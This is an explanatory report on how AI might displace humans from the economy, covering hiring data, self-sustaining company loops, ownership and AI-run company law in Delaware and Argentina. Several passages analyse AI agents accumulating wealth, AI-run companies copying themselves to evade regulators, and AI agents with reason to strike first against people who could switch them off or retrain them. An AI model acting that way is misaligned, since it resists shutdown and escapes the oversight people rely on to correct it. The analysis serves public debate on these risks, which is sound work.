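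Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but again none met its standard for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Epoch's work is unusually demanding, and employers in ordinary offices accept imperfect work from people every day, so models might do better there.

Partial scores can also hide how suddenly a job changes. An employer may save little by using a model while its work still needs careful checking. Once most of the model's work is acceptable at the first attempt, the employer can hand over the task almost immediately. Epoch removed basic chart-making from its tests because Fable 5.1 had reached that point, and Epoch now partly automates the task.

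### Jobs that companies did not fill

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with 33.4 million if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 rate. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall came mostly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

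The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The timing supports this, since in April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and could do few jobs by itself, while interest rates had risen from near zero to almost 5% in little over a year. AI is therefore a more plausible cause of the later losses than of the first ones.

Comparisons between groups of workers are better evidence. In industries that use AI widely, the share of entry-level job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that initial employment fell by five percentage points among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into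 lower-paying sectors. Hill thinks this strengthens the case that AI is partly responsible, but he does not rule out the technology industry's retreat from its earlier hiring boom as a cause (*A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, 2026).

Chatbots can answer many of the questions that call-centre workers handle, so call centres are a good place to look for substitution. Global call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. In middle-income countries, call centres grew in line with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing. A general slump would probably have hurt both. Of the call-centre workers in these countries who changed jobs, only about 11% moved to better-paid fields such as software, and half moved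 to other service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

Yet *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the outsourcing industry in the Philippines, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, is still growing. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* quotes the economist Torsten Slok, who thinks AI is making the industry expand. This growth and the global decline can both be real. The Philippine figure includes much more than call centres, and the decline began in rich countries, which may have moved some of the work abroad.

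The job losses so far are too small to show that companies no longer need people, but slower hiring can weaken workers' bargaining power well before many of them lose their jobs. An accountant is less able to object to a pay freeze if finding another job would take a year instead of a month. Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, argues for this reason that governments should aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments to people who lose their jobs. Payments could replace their income but would not give them an employer that needed them.

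### Workers without an employer

A company can also need people's work but give them very little influence. *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees* (Davis, 2026) describes an "algorithmic corporation" that has no employees and hires contractors through an app. The delivery company DoorDash already has about 23,700 employees and eight million drivers who are not employees, roughly 340 drivers per employee. Software does much of the hiring, assessing, paying and firing of such workers on delivery and taxi apps.

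Audiences once laughed at Davis for suggesting that shops might make people bid against each other for shifts, but American hospitals now find nurses this way. He quotes a report about a nurse called Ashley, who keeps lowering her rate until it is well below a living wage. The hospital still needs a nurse, but not Ashley in particular. She and the other bidders might have agreed on a minimum rate, but they probably never meet.

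Davis expects AI to make this worse by letting companies work out the lowest wage each person will accept. If an app's data show that a worker is behind with her bills, the company can offer her less. That would undermine the assumption in Restrepo's model that competition keeps wages close to the value of the work. A worker whose labour saved $40 of compute might receive $15 because the company had worked out she could not afford to refuse.

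This challenges the view that companies serve people because they cannot run without them. A company may depend on millions of workers yet be able to ignore any one of them, unless they can act together or the law guarantees them minimum protections. Davis thinks governments could prevent much of this by treating anyone who meets certain standards as an employee, with the usual rights. Such a law could give Ashley a minimum wage, but it could not make the hospital hire her if a machine could do the job for less.

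## Whether companies will still need human customers and owners

Walter Reuther, who led the American car workers' union, used to tell a story about touring an automated Ford engine plant in the 1950s. A manager asked how he would collect union dues from the machines, and Reuther asked how the manager would get them to buy Fords. People often make the same objection to the idea that AI could displace humans, arguing that even a company without workers has to sell to someone.

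Consumers buy most of what the American economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70% of output, and YCharts' *US Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026) gives 68% for September 2025, against a long-term average of 64%. But the current share is not a minimum. Household consumption is only about 40% of output in China, which puts far more into factories, housing and railways. In the United States it fell to about half in 1944, when the government was buying tanks and aircraft.

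Reuther's question also gives no single company a reason to keep its workers. Suppose a carmaker replaces staff who earn $50 million a year and spend $500,000 of it on the company's cars. It saves a hundred times what it loses in sales. If every company does this, they may all lose customers, but none of them can prevent that by keeping its own staff.

The carmaker's savings go to its owners as profit or to its customers as lower prices, and whoever receives them can spend or invest them. The economy might slump as companies that sold to workers closed, but the surviving companies would make what the remaining buyers wanted. Moody's Analytics estimated in 2025 that the top tenth of American earners already accounted for about half of consumer spending. Most people could therefore lose their influence as customers long before companies ran out of buyers.

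### A steel company and a robot company

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI, took this idea to its limit in his 2016 Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy*. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers are supporting their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother uses the car to drive her child to football practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, because each change raises profits. A fund run by an algorithm buys the shares, and the batteries now go into lorries that carry raw materials to other companies like it. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep building mines, railways and even spacecraft for no one's benefit.

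Alexander's simplest example has two companies. One makes mining robots from steel, the other uses mining robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. They form a closed production loop, a set of firms that trade only with one another and have no human customers.

Suppose a robot produces 12 tonnes of steel in its one-year life and takes 5 tonnes to build. A thousand robots produce 12,000 tonnes, enough to build 2,400 robots for the next year. The stock multiplies by 2.4 every year, so after ten years there are about 6.3 million robots, even though the steel company and the robot maker have sold only to each other. If a robot costs 8 tonnes of steel, the steel company gains 4 tonnes on each one and the robot maker gains 3. A different price would change how they split the 7 tonnes, but not the total.

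If human owners took out all of those 7 tonnes, each robot would leave just enough steel to replace itself, and growth would stop. If they took *c* tonnes per robot, the number of robots would multiply by (12 − *c*) / 5 each year, so they could take 2 tonnes and the number would still double. They might sell the steel to a bicycle maker, which would give the loop human customers. The same machines could serve people well or not at all, depending on who owned the two companies and how much the owners took out.

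A real loop would also need ore, energy, chips and spare parts, and no step could depend on scarce human labour. No economy seems close to this. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives one reason to think so. If machines could already multiply without a shortage of workers holding them back, each advance in technology could permanently raise the growth rate, but the most advanced economies have grown at a fairly steady rate for a very long time.

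### An economy with no shoppers

The mathematician John von Neumann described this kind of economy in a 1937 paper. His model starts with a list of production processes, each of which turns some quantities of goods into others over a period. Workers enter the model only through the food and other necessities they consume, which count as inputs just as coal does. The economy reinvests all other output.

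Von Neumann asked how fast such an economy could grow if every part grew at the same rate. The answer is the largest number *α* for which some mix of processes produces at least *α* times as much of every good as it uses up. In the steel loop *α* is 2.4. If building a robot also took a year, the stock would multiply by 2.4 only every two years, or by about 1.55 a year. He also proved that *α* equals the lowest interest factor at which no process earns more than the interest. A lender of the 5 tonnes for a robot could therefore ask for 12 tonnes back a year later.

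Now suppose each robot needs a human attendant who consumes the equivalent of 3 tonnes of steel a year. Putting a robot to work then takes 8 tonnes instead of 5, and the stock multiplies by only 1.5 a year. If software replaces the attendant, the figure returns to 2.4. In the model this is purely an improvement, because the attendant's consumption mattered only as a means of making more steel. Companies must sell to someone, as Reuther said, but in an economy like this the buyer can always be another company.

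### Why anyone would build a loop

Slate Star Codex also gives a reason to doubt that such an economy would form. People existed before companies, so the first companies had to sell to people. Later companies could sell to those companies, and so on, but all of them ultimately existed to satisfy human demand. Nobody demands a loop of companies that serves no one, so Alexander concludes that one would form only by accident.

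He mentions a small accident of this kind from 2011, when two sellers' pricing programs pushed the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million on Amazon. One program set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, while the other set its price just below the first's, so each round raised both prices by about 27%. Nobody bought the book at that price, and the price fell once a person noticed. Keeping a whole industry supplied with ore is much harder than raising a price by accident.

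But people might build a loop on purpose, because they invest to have more later and a loop that multiplied by 2.4 every year would be an extraordinary investment. Its owners might leave it alone for thirty years, or a government might do so to gain military strength later. They would still own it, as a saver owns an account they never touch, but they would be relying on the companies to honour a claim that nobody had used for decades.

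A commenter on Alexander's essay thought machines could replace managers and investors but not billions of consumers. Even if AI made almost everyone economically obsolete, a few million very rich people would still own the first AI systems, and companies would serve them. This is a good reason to doubt that human demand would disappear altogether, but demand from those owners would not protect people who own nothing.

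### Who owns the companies

Alexander thinks humans will probably always be the "stockholders of last resort". People have to put up the money for the first company, and if that company invests in a second and the second in a third, the chain of owners still leads back to people. He is not certain of this, but the argument describes most companies today reasonably well.

The chain leads to relatively few people, however. In 2025, 56% of American families owned shares in some form, including through funds and retirement accounts, down from 58% in 2022 (Beren, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*, 2026). Many of them own very little. The poorer half of households holds 1.1% of company shares and mutual funds (Federal Reserve, *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, 2026). The top tenth owns 88% of the shares that households hold outside retirement accounts (Liverance,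 *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5*, 2026). If American households owned the steel loop in the same proportions as they own shares and funds, the poorer half would receive about 11 kilograms of every tonne it paid out.

Poorer families tend to have a larger share of their wealth in their homes, which Trammell and Patel expect to be nearly useless to an automated economy. Ordinary savers also cannot buy into the private companies that hold much of the new wealth from AI. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

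What happens next depends on how much people save. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that everyone will have equally good AI investment advice and so earn the same return. The distribution of wealth would then stay roughly as it was when AI took over all work. But Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep growing, because the rich tend to save more and have access to better investments. If two steel loops start at equal size, and the owners of one withdraw 2 tonnes per robot while the owners of the other withdraw nothing, the first group has about 14% of the robots after ten years.

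In either case, a person without shares could no longer work her way into owning some.

### People with no shares

Families without shares would depend on gifts or government payments if their wages disappeared. Alexander hopes governments and charities would give every citizen a few shares. Alaska already does something similar by paying residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor roughly halved the payment, to about $1,000, because the state was short of money. Residents had no shares in the fund that they could sell or vote.

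The payments could be affordable. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* considers a gift worth $500,000 to every person on Earth. This would cost about $4,000 trillion, more than thirty times the world's yearly output, but the owners of AI could soon afford it if the economy doubled every few months. The essay also warns that powerful people would have less incentive to care about everyone else. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz calls such payments charity because the recipients would have no leverage, though he thinks they would at least be cheap relative to total wealth.

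Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about redistribution within democracies, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage them to work. They are less hopeful about poor countries, which have often grown quickly by using imported machinery and know-how to make their workers more productive. If machines could do the work alone, these countries could no longer grow this way, and countries' incomes per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with. A garment worker in Bangladesh, for example, might have no shares in the companies that replaced her and no vote in the countries that could tax them.

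### Companies without owners

The chain of shareholders does not have to end with a person, because companies can own one another. Suppose two companies each own 90% of the other, and people own the remaining 10% of each. If one company earns $100 and both pay out everything they receive, people get $10 from the first company, $9 from the second, $8.10 from the first again, and so on until they have the whole $100. But if both companies pay out only half, people get about $9 in total and the companies keep about $91.

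Votes also matter, since shareholders could replace directors who refused to pay. Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, bars a company from voting its own shares through another company it controls. In the example, people's 10% would therefore carry all the votes. But ten companies that each owned 10% of each of the other nine might avoid this rule, because none would control another. People would then have only 10% of the votes. Japanese companies built up smaller cross-holdings after the Second World War, partly to protect their managers from takeovers.

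The law professor Shawn Bayern argues that American law may already allow a company with no owners. In his proposed method, someone forms a limited liability company, signs an agreement that commits it to following an AI system's decisions, and then resigns as its only member. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this, and many states' laws dissolve such a company if it goes about three months without a member.

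Organisations without owners have controlled large businesses for decades. A foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes the diabetes drug Ozempic. The foundation has a charter and a board but no shareholders, and Novo Nordisk behaves much like other drug companies. But people sit on the foundation's board, and a Danish public authority supervises the foundation. The lack of an owner would matter more if AI agents made the board's decisions.

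Alexander imagines a philanthropist who sets up an automated charity to fund mathematical research. He argues that if it held 0.1% of the world's money, its fixed preference for mathematics would have only that much influence, and the economy would still mostly serve people. This is true when the charity opens, but Trammell and Patel expect foundations and trusts that spend slowly to gain a growing share of wealth. American foundations must generally spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but returns in a fully automated economy might be several times higher. If the charity earned 20% and spent 5%, its assets would grow by 14% a year. If everyone else's grew by 7%, the charity's share of the world's wealth would rise from 0.1% to half in about 110 years.

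People could stop it by saving more, taxing it or changing its charter, if they still had the power to do so. Alexander's real example was the DAO, an investment fund that had no managers and followed its members' votes through software on the Ethereum network. Weeks after he wrote about it, an attacker drained about a third of its roughly $150 million. The fund still needed people when its software failed, because investors could get their money back only after most Ethereum users agreed to change the network's records.

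### AI agents that keep a little for themselves

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves". The law does not currently recognise any AI system as an owner, but a program with the password to a cryptocurrency account can spend the money in it. Alexander imagines a taxi app that matches drivers with passengers and keeps a small part of each fare to pay anyone who will run the software. The government could arrest the programmer but would have no company to close.

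An economy could have many such agents even if people owned everything at first. Beren Millidge (2024) argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that owners would not be able to capture all the value their capital produced. Suppose someone rents computing power to an AI agent for $100 because she does not know that the agent can earn $101 with it. If the agent can keep the extra dollar, it can invest it. If 1% of human wealth passed to AI agents in each round of investment, people's share would fall to half after 69 rounds and to about 37% after 100. Faster growth would shorten the rounds.

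Like Matthew Barnett, Millidge compares humanity to the landed aristocracy, but he asks why the aristocracy lost its dominance when it had begun the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics. Land had been the main form of capital, but the highest returns now came from factories and railways. Aristocrats could not buy a share of every new business, partly because many industrialists started with a small loan and reinvested their own profits. Even today, no fund can buy into every promising start-up. A commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* replies that aristocrats were individuals, many of whom gained from industry or became industrialists themselves. But this defends the outcome without disputing that the aristocracy lost its dominance, and Millidge himself thinks people might live far more richly than they do now while their share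 of the economy shrank towards zero.

The weakest part of Millidge's argument is the leak, which requires agents that can keep what they earn. A company's software normally earns money for the company. Millidge accepts that there is little economic incentive to build fully independent agents, though he thinks they could arise by mistake, by malice or through a slow increase in autonomy. His 1% calculation also leaves out any wealth that flows back to people, although he expects some of the AI economy's surplus to reach them. If people recovered half a percent of the agents' wealth in each round, perhaps by renting them land, the human share would settle at one third instead of falling to zero.

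In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, Kulveit agrees with Millidge and expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero. Mowshowitz thinks AI agents would find it hard to trade if the law barred them from owning anything, but would end up with nearly all capital if they were allowed to own it, because the highest returns would go to whichever AI systems were told to pursue them.

### A hundred layers between a mine and a person

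Alexander worries that even if people owned every company and bought the final products, a long chain of companies could separate those people from the earliest suppliers. A mine might supply a steelworks that supplied a toolmaker, and so on through a hundred companies before someone bought a car. If each company's aims differed slightly from those of the company it supplied, the mine's aims could be very different from the car buyer's.

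Suppose each layer keeps 99% of the previous layer's purpose. After 100 layers, about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) is left. At 98% per layer, about 13% would be left. The calculation assumes that the losses always accumulate and that nobody corrects them. It also treats purpose as measurable, which is a large simplification.

Markets correct some of these losses. A toolmaker whose steel cracks will change suppliers, and if drivers refuse to buy a bad car, its parts suppliers lose sales too. If such checks restored the full purpose after every ten layers, it would never fall below about 90%. But customers mostly check the product itself, so a mine can deliver perfect iron ore while poisoning a river. In a closed loop, these checks would keep each company useful to the next one but wouldn't make any of them useful to people.

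Layers of ownership cause a similar problem. A nurse may save through a pension fund, which pays an asset manager, which holds shares in a company whose managers already have more control than its owners. Millidge describes such chains as full of middlemen who take some of the money and leave the saver with no control. If AIs ran these companies, the nurse might receive a growing pension from businesses she could neither understand nor influence. Alexander adds that a company built to maximise shareholder value might not care whether its present shareholders were alive, as long as other companies would invest in their place.

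### Living on property

Barnett compares future humanity to retired people, who often live well. American families headed by someone aged 75 or older are now the country's wealthiest age group, helped by a rising stock market, according to ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026). Mowshowitz would be delighted to have a thousand times his present wealth and never age, even if other people owned whole galaxies. He does not object to such inequality in itself as long as he can enjoy his share in peace, but he accepts that great wealth tends to become power.

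Retired people have protections that humans in general might lack if AI replaced them all at work. Younger workers fund much of retirees' income through taxes, partly because these workers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, reasons an AI-run company would not have. Pensioners also vote, and many are customers that companies want.

Pessimists mainly answer that property rights last only while someone enforces them. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, compares relying on human property law against superintelligent AI to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. Unenforced claims have failed even among humans. In 1918 Russia's new Bolshevik government cancelled the tsar's foreign debts. More than a million French savers still had their bond certificates, but no Russian court would make the government pay.

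## Whether law and states will keep companies tied to humans

The French bondholders needed a court, as does any company that wants to collect a debt or evict a squatter. A company depends on the law even more than a person does, since the law creates it. States have used this dependence mostly by finding the humans who run a company and holding them responsible for what it does.

### How the law reaches a company

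A British company must give the public register its directors' names and a postal address, so that a customer it has cheated knows where to send court papers. At least one director must be a human being. Delaware requires every director of a corporation to be human, but it lets a company manage a limited liability company, a looser form popular with small businesses.

Courts can fine these humans, ban them from running companies (for up to 15 years in Britain) or send them to prison. In 2015 an American judge sentenced Stewart Parnell, the head of Peanut Corporation of America, to 28 years for knowingly shipping food contaminated with salmonella. Nine people had died. Some offences don't require knowledge. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, who had been fined $250 over rats in a Baltimore warehouse.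 Park had delegated the cleaning, but he had the authority to make sure somebody did it.

Prosecutors use these powers sparingly. Only one senior Wall Street banker went to prison over the 2008 financial crisis. Still, an executive deciding whether to hide a test result has to consider the possibility of prosecution.

*Law at the Speed of AI* explains that Australian law extends some of these duties to any person who takes part in a company's decisions or can significantly affect its finances. Apart from not being a person, an AI agent could fit this description.

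### When an AI agent makes the decision

Suppose a company can earn $10 million by dumping waste illegally, with a 20% chance of being caught and fined $30 million. The expected fine is $6 million, so a company that cares only about money will dump the waste. A fine above $50 million should stop it, but only if the company can pay. In general, a fine deters such a company only if *p* × min(*F*, *A*) exceeds *G*, where *p* is the chance of getting caught, *F* the fine, *A* the assets a court can reach and *G* the gain. If the company pays out its profits as they arrive and never holds more than $5 million, its expected loss is at most $1 million, however large the fine.

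A 20% chance of three years in prison would deter many human managers from breaking the law, even for a large bonus, and they cannot transfer the sentence to a subsidiary. An AI agent does not face prison. Its developer may have trained it to obey the law, and it might then refuse a scheme that a greedy manager would approve, but the threat of punishment would have played no part in the refusal.

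Courts can instead hold the nearest human or company responsible, and so far they have. When Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay the passenger about 800 Canadian dollars. The case was easy because a solvent airline plainly operated the chatbot.

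Keeping a company tied to humans is harder when its only human is a director who decides nothing. If the company's agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and she spends five minutes checking each one, checking a single day's decisions would take her almost five weeks without sleep. The law could make her liable anyway, as it did Park. Sensible people would then refuse the job, and it might go to someone who needed the fee and had no assets worth seizing.

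Even without AI, a law requiring human directors may not keep humans in control of a company. A 1998 review of the Channel Islands' finance industry estimated that residents of Sark, an island of fewer than 600 people, held about 15,000 company directorships. Three residents appeared to hold at least 1,600 each. They met the legal requirement that directors be human, but they can't have known much about what their companies were doing.

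Intent would also be hard to prove in an AI-run company. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, notes that a company's guilt depends on what its employees intended. An AI-run company's intentions would be somewhere in its agents' reasoning logs, which might run to billions of documents. Some developers are also training models to reason in forms that people find harder to read. Even honest directors get little help from company law, which *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as poorly suited to guiding them on the effects of AI. The paper looks to AI regulation and industry standards instead.

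### Companies with nobody in charge

In 2014, Shawn Bayern published a method for leaving an AI system in control of a company by having the last member resign. The system would have most of a business owner's legal powers, although no legislature had voted to grant them. Bayern suggested that, in places where a company with no members is dissolved, two companies could each become the other's only member before the humans left.

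Critics, among them the lawyer Matthew Scherer, reply that the legislators who wrote these laws plainly expected companies to have members. A judge could dissolve a company without members, or hold its creator responsible for what it did. Nobody knows which side is right, because no court has ruled on such a company.

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the law professor Lynn LoPucki argues that the danger exists even without Bayern's device, because an algorithm can control a company that still has a human owner on paper. Most types of company in most countries allow this. LoPucki expects such companies to do best in crime and terrorism, where an algorithm has the greatest advantage over humans because it cannot be punished. Governments often do not know who controls the companies they register, so they would struggle to find the ones controlled by algorithms. If one government tightened its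 rules, these companies could move their registration to another that wanted the fees.

The United States has since tried to find out which humans own or control its companies, and has largely given up. A 2021 law required most companies to report this to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted those formed in the United States.

Enforcement would be even harder because AI software can be copied. In a paper published in December 2026, Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against dangerous AI, call AI-run companies "M-corps", short for machine corporations. As Markovic describes their scenario, thousands of these companies register in the Marshall Islands and trade in America or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group of companies challenges the case in court, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies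 and forms new ones to hold them. Another copy of the software can run each new company, whereas a human gang would need people, any of whom might be arrested or turn informer.

Courts can already reverse transfers meant to cheat creditors, and can sometimes treat several companies under one controller as a single business. But someone first has to prove that the companies are connected. If closing a company takes a regulator six months and registering another takes an afternoon, the regulator cannot keep up by closing them one at a time. It would do better to target something all the companies need, such as bank accounts.

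Hoel and Aguirre suggest using international rules against money laundering to cut such companies off from banks. They also want every company to have at least one identifiable human with real control over it, and every AI agent to carry an identifier, like a number plate, that leads to a human supervisor. *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) proposes a similar test for anyone deciding whether to deal with an unfamiliar company. The company gets no access if its chain of control, whether through shell companies or software, leads to no human or other accountable party. Hoel and Aguirre admit they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as the accountable human, which Sark suggests is a serious gap.

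Laws that deny AI legal personhood would do little to keep companies tied to humans. At least four American states have such laws, according to Markovic, including Idaho, which passed its law in 2022. The European Parliament proposed considering a status of "electronic persons" in 2017 but decided by 2020 that liability should rest with people and companies. An AI-run company complies with all of these rules, because the company is the legal person. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is more useful. It prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm on its own. To recover damages, though, a victim still has to find a defendant who can pay.

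### Giving AI agents something to lose

By contrast, Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, propose letting AI agents make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them, which they think would make humans safer.

Their argument begins with a world where AI agents have their own goals but no rights. People can switch the agents off or retrain them at any time, so the agents have reason to strike first, and people who realise this have reason to strike before the agents do. The numbers below are illustrative, and each pair lists the people's result first.

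| | AI agents keep the peace | AI agents attack |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **People attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whether the other side keeps the peace (5 instead of 3) or attacks (1 instead of 0). Both sides therefore attack and get 1 each, although both would have preferred peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

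Trade could make peace worth more than a surprise attack. At present, an AI agent that designed a drug in return for computing time would have no remedy if the laboratory took the design and switched the agent off. If the agent could enforce the bargain, both sides would have more to gain from working together. If trade added 4 to each side's result when both keep the peace, peace would be worth 7, while a surprise attack would still be worth 5. *AI rights for human safety*, an online post about the argument, compares this to the way trade discourages war between countries.

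Peace is still not guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack as well. With these numbers, keeping the peace is the better choice if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other side will keep it too. If trade added only 2.5, the chance would have to be above two in three, and if it added less than 2, attacking would always be the better choice again. Britain and Germany were among each other's largest trading partners in 1913, the year before they went to war.

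Much therefore depends on what people could still sell. A reader commenting on *AI rights for human safety* asks, "Are we all to be entertainers?" and wonders whether AI agents would eventually find other AI agents more entertaining. In Restrepo's model, human work keeps some value as long as it saves computing power. But the saving might be tiny compared with what the agents could gain by taking people's land and power stations.

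The proposal could also lead to displacement by peaceful, legal means. If Mowshowitz is right about where capital would go once AI agents could own it, giving them property rights might prevent a war and still displace humans. Salib and Goldstein are mainly trying to prevent catastrophe, and someone who thinks violent conflict is likely might reasonably accept that tradeoff, but it is a bad one for anyone who expects the agents to follow instructions.

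Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) also suggest an answer to the problem of copies. They argue that incentives and selection would push companies controlled by AI, which they call A-corps, to become lasting organisations with coherent goals, which the law could identify and which would respond to liability. An A-corp with a valuable name, long contracts and a warehouse full of stock has reason to avoid being sued, but a swindler's company doesn't, and LoPucki expects swindlers to arrive first.

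### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

More than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated in Delaware, so its company law matters well beyond the state. In July 2026, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argued in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* for a new type of company managed by an AI agent. They say that the law in several states already does not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company, and that a ban would drive such businesses offshore, beyond the reach of any court. A recognised legal form would at least give an injured customer somebody to sue. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, the firm leading the state's partnership with industry. Stan (2026) points out in *Delaware AIC* that the plan therefore comes from the official who would run it and the founder of the firm building it.

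The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would allow an Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, to own property, sue and be sued, and pursue any lawful purpose except banking. It would require each AIC to have an AI manager, whereas older laws require a human director. If an AIC lost its AI manager, its owner would have to run it and find a replacement within 30 days. A court could dissolve the company if it still had no AI manager after that time.

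Each AIC would have exactly one owner, called its member. An AIC could not own another AIC, and an AIC left without a member would have to close, which rules out Bayern's method. But the member could be an ordinary Delaware company, and for the trial it would have to be an organisation. There might therefore be several companies between an AIC and the nearest human, although the member would have to name an individual as its contact.

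Under the draft, a court would presume that the agent intended whatever it did and any consequence a prudent person would have foreseen. The court would also presume that the agent knew every fact it held or could work out. A claimant would not have to search a billion documents for evidence of intent.

Liability is less clear. An AIC must have enough assets to cover its debts plus a minimum sum that the Secretary of State would set. If it meets this requirement, the member is generally not liable for the AIC's actions, unless the member used it for fraud or a wilful breach of the law, or let it stray outside its stated purpose. Suppose the minimum is $250,000 and an AIC with little more than that does $5 million of damage. The shield implies that the victims can recover only what the AIC has. But another clause requires the member to keep topping up the AIC's capital and lets creditors enforce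 this, which, read literally, could make the member pay the rest. The main drafter told Spotlight Delaware that the purpose is to protect owners from automatic liability, as in any limited liability company. Legal scholars have questioned who would answer for an agent's bad behaviour, according to WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*.

AICs would exist only within a supervised 30-month trial. A committee that included Delaware's Attorney General and Chief Justice would choose the applicants, and each would have up to 24 months for its test. The committee could exempt them from particular state rules if the responsible agency agreed, but criminal and consumer-protection law would apply in full. Each applicant would have to swear that it could shut its agent down. The Secretary of State could suspend a test immediately and order the AIC dissolved,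 which is far more power than the state has over an ordinary company.

The public would see much less than officials would. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reports that many of the records companies submit would be exempt from the state's freedom of information law. On 26 October James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor to request documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). In his press release, carried by Targeted News Service, Comer complains of potential harm and a lack of transparency.

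By 19 November nobody had introduced the draft law in the General Assembly, but legislators expect to consider it in 2027. Its safeguards are substantial, and a company that wanted to escape the law would be unlikely to volunteer for them. The period after the trial is more worrying, because Delaware has a financial incentive to attract these companies, as LoPucki warned. Company taxes and fees bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new type of company would be a huge benefit to its finances.

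### Argentina's non-human corporation

In June 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced a plan for a "non-human corporation" run by AI agents or robots. His government's bill would let such a company sign contracts and hold assets without any human shareholders, whereas Delaware would require an owner.

*Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that even the most autonomous version of these companies, which keeps its records on a blockchain, needs a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature. It also needs a human promoter, who has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. This would tie the company to a human much more strongly than Delaware's proposal would, because the promoter could lose her house. But the liability appears to cover only obligations from when the company is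 set up, so if a company began with one rented server and later ran a fleet of lorries, there might be no human liable for the lorries.

The government had sent the bill to Congress by early July, and reporting in December still described it as a proposal.

### Why a state would go on protecting people

Both plans, and every law they would change, depend on a government that cares what happens to people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments care partly because, like companies, they need people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials.

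In the United States, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue, so a government that let its workers fall ill or go hungry would soon have less to spend. The need for soldiers has also helped people win rights. Before the First World War, about 40% of British men could not vote. Britain began conscripting men in 1916, and in 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30. Suffrage campaigners had demanded this for decades, but the war made it awkward to deny the vote to men returning from the trenches.

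Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's communist government, which had thousands of armed police, soldiers and militiamen ready. Some of the militiamen had stayed away, and the commanders held the rest of the force back. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. If the government had relied on armed drones, its whole force would have been present.

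AI could remove the state's need for people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A state might tax AI-run companies instead of wages, defend itself with machines and use software to process permits and benefits. Each change would have an innocent reason, such as to lower taxes on work or save soldiers' lives. Governments would also face pressure from one another, because a country that kept human pilots on principle might lose to one that did not.

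### What oil states suggest

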